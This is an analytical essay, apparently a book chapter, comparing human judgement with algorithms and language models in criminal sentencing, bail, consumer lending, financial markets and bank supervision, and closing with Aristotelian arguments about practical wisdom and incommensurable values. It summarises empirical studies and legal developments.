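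Congress created the commission in 1984, and its sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. They work much like a point scale. A judge finds the offence level, from 1 to 43, and the offender's criminal-history category, from I to VI, and looks up a range of months in a table. Robbery starts at level 20, which means 33 to 41 months for someone in the lowest category and 70 to 87 months for someone in the highest. Brandishing a gun adds five levels, so the range for the lowest category becomes 57 to 71 months. Judges could go outside the range only if a case had features that the commission hadn't adequately considered.

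The guidelines reduced noise, though perhaps by less than Frankel had hoped. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to about 11%. Some discretion also moved to prosecutors, who could change the sentencing range by choosing a different charge. If two prosecutors charge the same conduct differently, the defendants face different ranges, and this disparity won't show up in a study that compares only judges.

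In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges had been raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory. Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges then doubled.

But the guidelines had also been a source of bias. Following Congress, they treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people convicted of crack offences were Black. While the guidelines were mandatory, a judge who thought the ratio unjust still had to apply it. Two years after *Booker*, the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could depart from the guidelines for that reason. Some of the new variation between judges therefore came from correcting an error they had all been required to make, even though it increased measured disparity.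 Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010, 24 years after setting it.

### Language models on the bench

Two experiments at the University of Chicago compared language models with federal judges on identical cases. The first reused a 2016 study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, the reverse of the judges' decisions. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model.

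In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran report that they tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran doubt that courts should want such strictness in many cases. However, the judges' side of the comparison is imprecise because there were only 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version.

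Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a technical question. They had to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska when the case was before a court in Wyoming or South Dakota. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing between two states.

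"Error" in this experiment means a departure from the law, and how serious that is depends on the kind of law. Wyoming has a rule, under which courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Suppose two neighbours from Kansas collide just across the border in Nebraska. Under Wyoming's rule, Nebraska law applies. Under South Dakota's standard, one judge might give most weight to the place of the accident and another to the drivers' shared home. Because the standard lets judges weigh these connections, Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who reaches the less obvious answer may be using discretion properly.

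Discretion can't explain all of the judges' errors, though, because they also departed from the law when they had a clear rule. They followed the rule more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spamann had run the original experiment with Daniel Klerman. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) published in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they reported that decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules. They found some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party.

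The experiment covers one narrow question of the kind a judge's clerks would normally research, and GPT-5 may also have seen the original study in training. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides broader evidence from six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The decisions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied much less than those of the human participants, who included legal professionals. But the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Whether a judge should bend the law out of mercy is a separate question about wisdom.

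### When everyone makes the same mistake

A useful side effect of noise is that a second decision-maker may catch the first one's mistake. Suppose two judges each independently get 20% of cases wrong. Both will be wrong in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), so an appeal from one to the other has a good chance of exposing an error. If both follow the same algorithm and it gets 20% of cases wrong, both will get those same cases wrong, and an appeal from one to the other won't expose the error.

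Most real situations fall in between. If e is the error rate of each decision-maker and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

probability that both are wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 12%, three times the figure for independent judges.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) analysed what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions share one scoring rule. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared rule can look like the best choice to each institution separately and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a loss of the diversity that comes from having several decision-makers. Banks that share a credit model and investors who share a trading model face the same problem.

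A defender can reply that the size of the error matters as well as the correlation. A shared algorithm that is wrong in 3% of cases leaves fewer people with an uncorrectable mistake than two independent judges who are each wrong in 20%, and so both wrong in 4%. Shared errors are also easier to find and fix, since one correction reaches everyone, although the fix may not come quickly. The crack ratio was visible to everyone and still lasted 24 years. The philosophical paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. It also argues that concerns about people's control over their own prospects can count for or against monoculture.

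A court might instead ask a second model, made by another company, but the evidence suggests that this would help less than one might hope. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three models on 500 questions from federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. GPT-4o agreed with the court on 54% of the questions and Claude 3.5 on 53%. The two models agreed with each other on 79%, compared with about half if their disagreements with the court had been independent. Some of that overlap may come from the summaries the researchers used, which could have tilted a question towards one side. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

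Models can agree with each other without agreeing much with people, so their agreement isn't proof that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models grade legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 with each other on how comprehensive the reasoning was, while the people scored only 0.09. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). That average is itself an unreliable standard, because the three people hardly agreed with each other.

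*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar difference in spread on 25 questions about what is reasonable. Model answers were often within the range of human answers but clustered much more tightly. If half the public thinks a precaution was reasonable and half doesn't, a model that gives the same answer every time hides that disagreement.

However, models can differ widely on value-laden questions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other party could get full compensation. All five correctly worked out the price at which breaking the contract would be profitable, but in the basic version GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine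 models translated European Union provisions into formal logic and split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a point on which legal commentators also disagree.

If each court chose its own model, the outcome of a case could again be a matter of luck, depending on which model the court bought instead of which judge was assigned. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, suggests that the parties to a contract name a "model of record" in advance. That would restore consistency, but the parties would also be choosing a view of what a promise is worth, perhaps without knowing it.

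### Cases that are alike only on paper

Judges may already follow formulas of their own. Manchanda and colleagues tested this on 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, in which 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets a defendant go without paying, and a bond that requires money. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for short decision trees (chains of questions about things like age and past warrants) that reproduced the rulings. They set aside the cases that every good tree got wrong, about 18% of the total, and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

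Removing the hardest cases first makes any formula look better, so the result doesn't show that five questions can explain 85% of all a magistrate's decisions. The differences between magistrates are more striking. Age mattered for all of them, but they combined it with other facts in different ways. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the decision trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time.

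Decisions on similar cases matched about 55% of the time when different magistrates made them and 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both. The gap between these figures is more informative than the 55% itself, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people who each refused that share at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the matched cases were probably not a typical mix.

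The 18% of cases that no tree could explain bear on the objection that a formula can treat cases alike only if someone has recorded how they differ. The researchers read the forms for 100 of these cases and traced every one to a mistake on the form, a record from another county or a detail missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two assaults on family members, the charges were of the same class, but the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence there was worse. A formula that used only the charge would have treated the two cases alike, which would violate premise 1.

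A court could respond by recording more. If severity mattered in the assault cases, the court could add a box for it to the form, or have a language model read the magistrate's notes. The 18% also overstates how often magistrates knew something useful, since a wrongly ticked box is no reason to make an exception. The reason a magistrate wrote on the form may also not be the real reason for the decision. Unrecorded facts can't explain why the 208 federal judges disagreed, because they had all read the same files.

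Still, Aristotle's complaint about general laws also applies to forms. Manchanda and colleagues don't propose replacing magistrates, partly because someone has to notice when the data about a defendant are wrong.

### Answers that change with the wording

Premise 3 is less secure for language models than for point scales. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their 500 questions 20 times in the same words, with the models set to vary as little as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, as two judges' opinions might.

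Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. American courts often ask what an ordinary speaker would take a term to mean, and one federal appeals judge consulted language models on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, with nine phrasings of each question. Some changes were as small as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Small changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people. The researchers warn that a party to a case could choose the wording that produces the answer it wants.

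These models are now old, but GPT-5's perfect score in the accident experiment does not show that newer models have solved the problem. That experiment used a question with a clear legal answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions on which experienced judges had disagreed, and a model can be consistent on the first kind but not the second. Newer evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk for some tasks but not gone away. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade text, and compared their answers to reworded requests with their answers to exact repeats. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, though by a practically meaningful amount on only two. The size of the effect may be different in court, because deciding a lawsuit is a different task from grading text.

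People are sensitive to presentation too. The psychologist Andy Wills and his colleagues cite work showing that the order of evidence can sway legal professionals, including judges. A court has more control over a model, because it can fix the version and wording, then ask the same question many times. Suppose a model favours the defendant in 70% of runs. If the court took the majority answer from 21 runs, the defendant would win about 97% of the time.

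The court would then have a consistent answer to a question that was close for the model, and no one would know it was close unless the court also reported the 70%. Virginia removed a judge for settling a child custody question by tossing a coin. Posner still thinks a person should decide close cases. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which he said he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

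## Lending and financial markets

Consumer credit is probably the best case for letting an algorithm decide. A bail model has to use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime, but a lender's records show month by month whether borrowers paid, and there are millions of past loans to learn from. Repayment is also close to what the lender cares about, which is profit, so a lender, unlike a bail court, can measure both kinds of mistake in money. If it earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $9,000 when one defaults, then under the threshold formula it should lend to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%.

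Lending data have the same gap as the data in the bail studies, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly treats a group as risky, the lender refuses people in that group and never receives the repayments that would have exposed the mistake.

### How a score becomes a price

Most American car loans start at a dealership. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how the dealer can send a buyer's application to several lenders. Each lender usually gets a credit bureau report, which includes a FICO score (a general credit score, where higher means safer) if the buyer has enough credit history. The lender also uses its own score. A program combines these with facts such as the buyer's debts, income and loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the car's value). It approves the clearly safe applications, rejects the clearly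 risky ones and sends the rest to a credit analyst, who doesn't see everything behind the program's recommendation. The lender then sorts applicants into tiers, which help set the interest rate.

A simplified one-year loan shows how risk turns into a rate. Let p be the probability of default, s the share of the loan that the lender recovers after a default, c its costs as a share of the loan and r the interest rate. For each dollar lent, the lender gets back 1 + r if the borrower repays and s if not, so it breaks even when

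(1 − p) × (1 + r) + p × s = 1 + c

Solving for r gives

r = (c + p × (1 − s)) / (1 − p)

If a lender's costs are 5% of the loan and it recovers 40% after a default, its break-even interest rate is about 6% for a borrower with a 2% risk of default, 12% at a 10% risk and 21% at a 20% risk. Overestimating the risk can therefore make a borrower pay more even when the loan is approved. Some lenders also want a higher return on riskier loans, which pushes the rate above break-even.

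### People and programs on the same applications

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of human and automated lending. It studies one of the ten largest American auto lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application to a person or the program. Of the about 2 million applications assigned this way, roughly 140,000 became loans.

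The human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4%, and the program's earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. The program's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. These are averages per loan, so they don't show which method earned more in total.

People and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The program did better on risky and complex ones, although one might expect a person to have the advantage in examining an unusual case. Part of the reason seems to be that people have limited ability to analyse complicated files, but Jansen and colleagues also found signs of a conflict of interest. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Because lenders compete for deals, an underwriter who wanted to win them had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under the limit, where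 the lender could still offer a competitive rate. Among loans just below 125%, the program's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years. This supports Aristotle's worry about officials with interests of their own more than it supports any claim about superior knowledge.

The experiment took place in fairly stable economic conditions. Khoei studied what happened when the COVID-19 pandemic made past data a poor guide. Two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, automated many more decisions once an applicant's FICO score passed certain cut-offs. Borrowers just above and below a cut-off are similar, so differences in their default rates can show the effect of automation. There was no significant difference before the pandemic, but afterwards automated loans were an estimated 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

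That estimate is very large, given that only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. It applies only to borrowers for whom crossing the cut-off changed who made the decision, and crossing it raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points. Khoei's broader comparison found a smaller increase, with three-year default rates rising by 2.6 percentage points at fully automated lenders relative to lenders that also used people. The study is a job market paper and has not been peer reviewed.

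Khoei's explanation is that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and human underwriters discounted them. They made smaller loans over shorter periods, while the programs kept lending much as before. The programs were like Plato's example of a doctor's written instructions that no longer suit the patient because the weather has changed. The automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders had updated their models with new data. An automated lender might reasonably accept a bad year or two for better results in other years, but only if it can survive them.

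### What a person can add to a model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, asked whether a person can improve a program's recommendations, whereas Jansen and colleagues compared a person with a program. They studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment used a platform whose machine-learning model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the limit and told them to use their expertise and private information.

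Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies and private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. A supplier who has talked to a small customer may know why it is short of cash this month, a fact that the model's data can miss.

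When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider made payment performance worse, but suppliers with the slider had a 68% larger increase in orders. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, a goal the model didn't include, rather than predicted badly. The order figures don't show which customers placed the orders, so this is only a plausible reading.

The experiment was short, and the researchers chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance. Costello was also on the platform's advisory board. The results compare more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider still had some. Before the experiment, the average supplier's lending already differed from the recommended limit by 62%.

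The two studies found different results in hard cases. People did worse than the program on complex car loans but improved the model's credit limits for obscure companies. This may be because they had different information and incentives. A supplier deals with its customers directly and loses its own money if they don't pay. An auto underwriter normally works from an application sent by a dealer, and may gain from a deal that later goes wrong. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when the decision used more soft information (facts that are hard to put into numbers), and less when they had conflicts of interest.

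How loan officers treat the AI's recommendation also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's advice critically instead of accepting it automatically.

### Who gains from better predictions

A loan officer at a traditional bank could charge a customer more because of race and leave no record of the reason. An algorithm that isn't given a borrower's race can't discriminate in that way, but it may still produce unequal prices. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared US mortgages with equal credit risk and found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders, which rely on online applications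 and automated decisions, had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller gaps in some periods on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

Better prediction can also widen differences between groups, even when the model has no errors. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) simulated what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced a standard statistical model with machine learning. According to the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, published on the economics site VoxEU, the data covered about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The new model rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the old one had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

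One possible reason was that the model had inferred people's race from other data. To check, the researchers first added race to the old model and then made that model more flexible. Adding race accounted for less than 10% of the improvement in accuracy, so most of the gain came from more complicated patterns in income, credit scores and similar data. The new model would have widened differences in interest rates, but it would also have helped disadvantaged groups get approved. Whether that is good for a group depends on how much its members value getting a mortgage at all compared with getting a low rate.

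A newer audit shows that a lending model made errors in both directions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a fully automated US platform made in 2019. It compared the profits from different groups of borrowers because default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most accepted applicants in one group have a risk near 2% while most in another have a risk near 9%. The second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same standard to both. But if the lender priced each person's risk correctly, both groups should be about equally profitable.

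The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. A model that the researchers trained on the platform's data underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women, which would explain why women paid too much for the risk they posed. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names and other data, and the profit figures cover only people who got loans, so they leave out any Black applicants whom the platform wrongly refused.

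Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them. A lender that rated women as lower risk because this made its predictions more accurate would be breaking the law, even though Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the same reason for including sex in COMPAS.

Another source of unequal treatment is the thin file, a credit report with too little information to separate safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have a 4% risk of default, the other 40 have a 24% risk, and the lender's limit is 10%. With detailed files, the lender approves the 60. With thin files, it can see only that the average risk is 12%, so it refuses all 100. The 60 safe applicants then have no chance to build the record they needed to get a loan. A more powerful model can do little about this, because the missing information was never recorded. In a 2021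 paper, *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores were less precise for minority and low-income Americans, mainly because their files contained less useful information.

### The lender's target and the borrower's interests

So far, the improvements have mostly benefited lenders. In the car loan experiment, the program's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters' loans, so some of its extra profit came from borrowers. The higher rates were not necessarily unfair, since the underwriters may have been undercharging to win deals, but borrowers would be unlikely to see them as an improvement.

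Approvals raise the same problem. Suppose the lender with the 10% threshold is financing a car that is worth an extra $3,000 to a borrower who repays, because she can get to a better job. If she defaults, losing the car and her credit record costs her $4,000. Counting both lender and borrower, a successful loan is worth $4,000 and a failed one costs $13,000, so lending does more good than harm up to a default risk of 4,000 / 17,000, or about 24%. A profit-maximising lender that charges everyone the same would refuse every applicant between 10% and 24%. It could charge them more, but that would take away part of the benefit and might cause more defaults. Blaming the lender for refusing would also be odd, since at a risk of 20% it would lose an average of $1,000 on each loan. Repayment records can't settle whether the public should cover that loss, so someone would have to decide.

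US law limits what lenders may do for profit, but those limits have recently weakened. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans intentional discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the act, had also recognised disparate impact since 1977. Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, though a lender could defend it by showing that it was necessary for judging creditworthiness. A gap in outcomes could therefore be lawful if it came entirely from accurate predictions of default.

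On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement. The CFPB argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, told Bloomberg Government that the rule invites banks and technology companies to discriminate by race, and that courts may reject it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's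 reading.

The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. Home loans still come under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own disparate impact laws. Coots and colleagues studied unsecured loans. Under the old rule, a platform whose model overestimated women's risk could face a disparate impact claim if it left gender out of the model and a claim of intentional discrimination if it put gender in. If courts accept the new rule, it removes the threat of a disparate impact claim at the federal level, but the women still pay too much for their loans.

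A refused applicant also has a right under the act to the specific reasons for the refusal, and the rule's main changes do not affect that right. A lender that uses a point scale can easily give reasons by listing the facts that lowered the applicant's score the most. In a more complicated model, the effect of one fact can depend on another. High debt might hurt an applicant only because her income varies from month to month, so giving "too much debt" as the reason would be true but incomplete. If she then pays off a card and applies again, it may make little difference. In the European Union, a court ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA extended the rules on automated decisions to some credit scores.

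### When many programs act alike

A single car loan hardly affects whether other people repay theirs. Financial markets are different because every sale can move the price that other traders respond to, and a prediction can become wrong because too many people act on it.

The best-known example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. US regulators reported that autumn that an investment company had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-speed trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. The rising volume made the program sell faster as prices fell. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. It recovered most of the loss within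 minutes of an automatic five-second pause in futures trading.

The program followed its instructions, but trading volume was a bad proxy for the number of willing buyers. How much the program contributed to the crash is disputed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. If he did contribute, the crash was partly a case of strategic behaviour, since fake orders work by misleading the people and programs that read market data.

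A short calculation shows why similarity is dangerous even without fraud. Suppose 100 funds each either buy or sell $10 million of a share, with equal probability. If N is the number of funds, σ the size of each trade and ρ the correlation between any two funds' decisions, the typical size of the imbalance between buying and selling (its standard deviation) is

σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If the funds decide independently, ρ is 0 and the typical imbalance is $100 million, because most trades cancel out. The imbalance rises to about $710 million if ρ is 0.5, and to $1 billion if all the funds use the same model. Each fund takes the same amount of risk in all three cases, so a regulator who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

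Making the models more accurate could increase ρ. In a VoxEU column on AI in central banking, the economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors point out that banks' AI systems all have the same objective, to maximise profit within certain constraints. As the systems improve, their solutions get closer to the best one, and therefore closer to each other. Such agreement may be welcome between judges, but it can be harmful in a market, where someone needs to buy when everyone else wants to sell.

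### An AI that supervises the banks

The same column imagines a central bank that uses an AI called BoB, which has processed far more data than any official could, to help supervise banks. The case for BoB is strong in routine work. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, describes how central banks already use machine learning to compile statistics, analyse the economy, oversee payment systems and supervise banks. Checking whether thousands of loans meet a written standard is fairly similar to credit scoring.

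But BoB would favour the best available methods and standard processes, so the banks it supervised would come to assess risk in much the same way. If they all judged the same asset unsafe in the same week, they would all try to sell it, so good supervision of each bank could make the whole system less stable.

Crises are also rare and unlike each other, so an algorithm has little to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, consider AI better suited to routine supervision than to crises for this reason. Human officials have the same problem, because a central banker who sees one or two major crises in a career doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. An algorithm's unreliable predictions are therefore no reason to assume that an experienced governor's instincts are reliable.

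The bigger difference between them is their objectives. BoB needs an objective before the crisis starts. If it were told to prevent bank failures, it would rescue every bank at any cost to taxpayers, and banks would take more risks because they knew this. If it were told to minimise the cost to taxpayers, it could let a bank fail and bring down ten others. Combining the two objectives would require weights, and few governments would want to announce in advance how much they would spend to protect savers, shareholders or foreign lenders. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. It would be hard to train a model to infer the authorities' objective from those two decisions, and the officials themselves may have been deciding it as they went along.

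Banks would also study BoB. If they learned that it examined their borrowing on the last day of each quarter, they could reduce it that day and raise it again the next. A supervisor can be less predictable, but only by giving up some of the consistency that made BoB attractive. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that AI already helps private firms optimise against existing regulations and helps people who want to damage the financial system.

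An obvious compromise is to let BoB analyse the data and leave the decision to people. Another VoxEU column, *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, argues that senior officials would then need to understand how an AI's advice differs from a human specialist's. They might also need to do so very quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to speed up financial crises, and if a committee takes a weekend to agree on a rescue, the banks' programs may finish selling before it decides.

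## Wisdom: the case for human judgement on questions of value

The officials who let Lehman Brothers fail and then rescued AIG had forecasts, but they could not learn from any forecast whom they ought to protect. Answering such questions well takes what Aristotle calls practical wisdom, which he describes in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a settled ability to reason correctly about what is good or bad for human beings and to act on the answer. Expertise is narrower, because a surgeon can be superb at removing tumours without asking whether a patient should want the operation. Prediction is narrower still, because it concerns only what will probably happen. Aristotle also distinguishes wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen, which he admires only if the goal is good. He thinks young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because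 wisdom requires a familiarity with particular situations that takes years to acquire.

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) applies a similar distinction to AI, in which intelligence is pursuing a given goal and wisdom is judging whether anyone should pursue it. Chang's example is a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back, feels better and goes on damaging it. An obvious objection is that a more intelligent patient would have foreseen the damage, so wisdom is just more intelligence. Chang replies that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a system with a bad goal would only pursue it more effectively as it became more intelligent. That is a good reply, but the painkiller example doesn't support it, because the patient's goal of being healthy was fine and foresight would have been enough. Some of what people call wisdom may therefore come with better prediction, and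 the dispute is about the part that doesn't.

Suppose two men each steal $900 from an employer. They are the same age, each has one old conviction, and a risk tool gives both a 4 out of 10. One lost the money gambling, and the other spent it on medicine for his daughter, whose insurance had lapsed. The tool may correctly rate them as equally likely to steal again, but whether they should get the same sentence is a question of value. There are four main arguments for leaving that question to a person.

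### When a case outruns the rule

The oldest of the four arguments starts from the variety of cases:

1. A just sentence depends on every fact that matters morally.
2. A rule lists in advance the facts that count.
3. Nobody can foresee every fact that will matter.
4. So any rule will sometimes produce an unjust sentence, and a person must be free to depart from it.

A court could depart from the set penalty in the father's favour in two ways. If the legislature set the penalty with greedy thieves in mind, a judge can reduce it as a matter of equity, which for Aristotle meant correcting a general law as the lawmaker would have done. If the legislature considered needy thieves and refused to make an exception, the father can only hope for mercy, which is a lighter punishment than the law entitles the court to impose. Mercy is especially hard to put into a rule, because if the law took two months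 off the sentence of every parent with a sick child, the father would be claiming a right rather than receiving mercy.

In The New Indian Express, Saai Sudharsan Sathiyamoorthy, an advocate at the Madras High Court, connects this argument to the legal rule against fettering discretion. Under this rule, officials with discretion may adopt a policy, but they act illegally if they refuse to listen to someone who says his case is different. Sathiyamoorthy thinks an AI that decides cases is doing something closer to legislating, because its training settled the answer before the case reached court.

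The best reply is that premise 2 is true of a point scale but not of every algorithm. A language model that read the father's file could take the medicine into account even if nobody had planned for such a case. Training fixes how the model responds to facts, but its decision still depends on the facts of the case. The same is true of a judge, whose character forms before the trial.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give some evidence for this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They point out that a law-abiding person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. They gave 22 language models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, then changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking it, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most models became more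 likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

In a small survey of 132 people, the context also changed the answers, but people shifted most when the person affected was someone close to them, whereas most models shifted most when the benefits were explicit. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react as they did to the changes. It isn't obvious which reactions were right, since a court might have good reason to disregard whose child needed the medicine.

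These dilemmas also make the task easier by stating the morally important facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise earlier tests for supplying these facts and for rarely checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. In a real file, the only trace of the daughter might be a pharmacy receipt. A good judge would ask about the receipt, and might ask whether the father had tried to get the medicine another way.

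A defender of algorithms can add that a court could keep a judge for exceptional cases. Someone would still have to notice that a case was exceptional, which is more likely when the defendant has a good lawyer. Even so, the argument from particular cases would then support only a right to ask for a human judge, not a requirement that one decide every case.

### Values without a common scale

Another argument holds that even a system with all the facts would have nothing to calculate:

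1. To find the best option, an algorithm needs a scale that ranks all the options.
2. Some values have no common scale.
3. Sentencing involves values of this kind.
4. So an algorithm can't find the best sentence.

Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Joseph Raz gave a test for them in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a judge is choosing between six months in prison for the father, which would treat his theft like anyone else's, and a community sentence, which would keep him with his daughter. She thinks neither option is better. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when she learns that the prison has slightly better food than she had assumed, she still doesn't think prison is better. So the options weren't equal, even though neither was better.

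A score can't represent her view. Let u be the score of each option. If neither option is better, their scores must be the same:

u(prison) = u(community sentence)

Better food raises the score of prison, so

u(prison with better food) > u(prison) = u(community sentence)

The score now ranks prison above the community sentence, and the judge doesn't.

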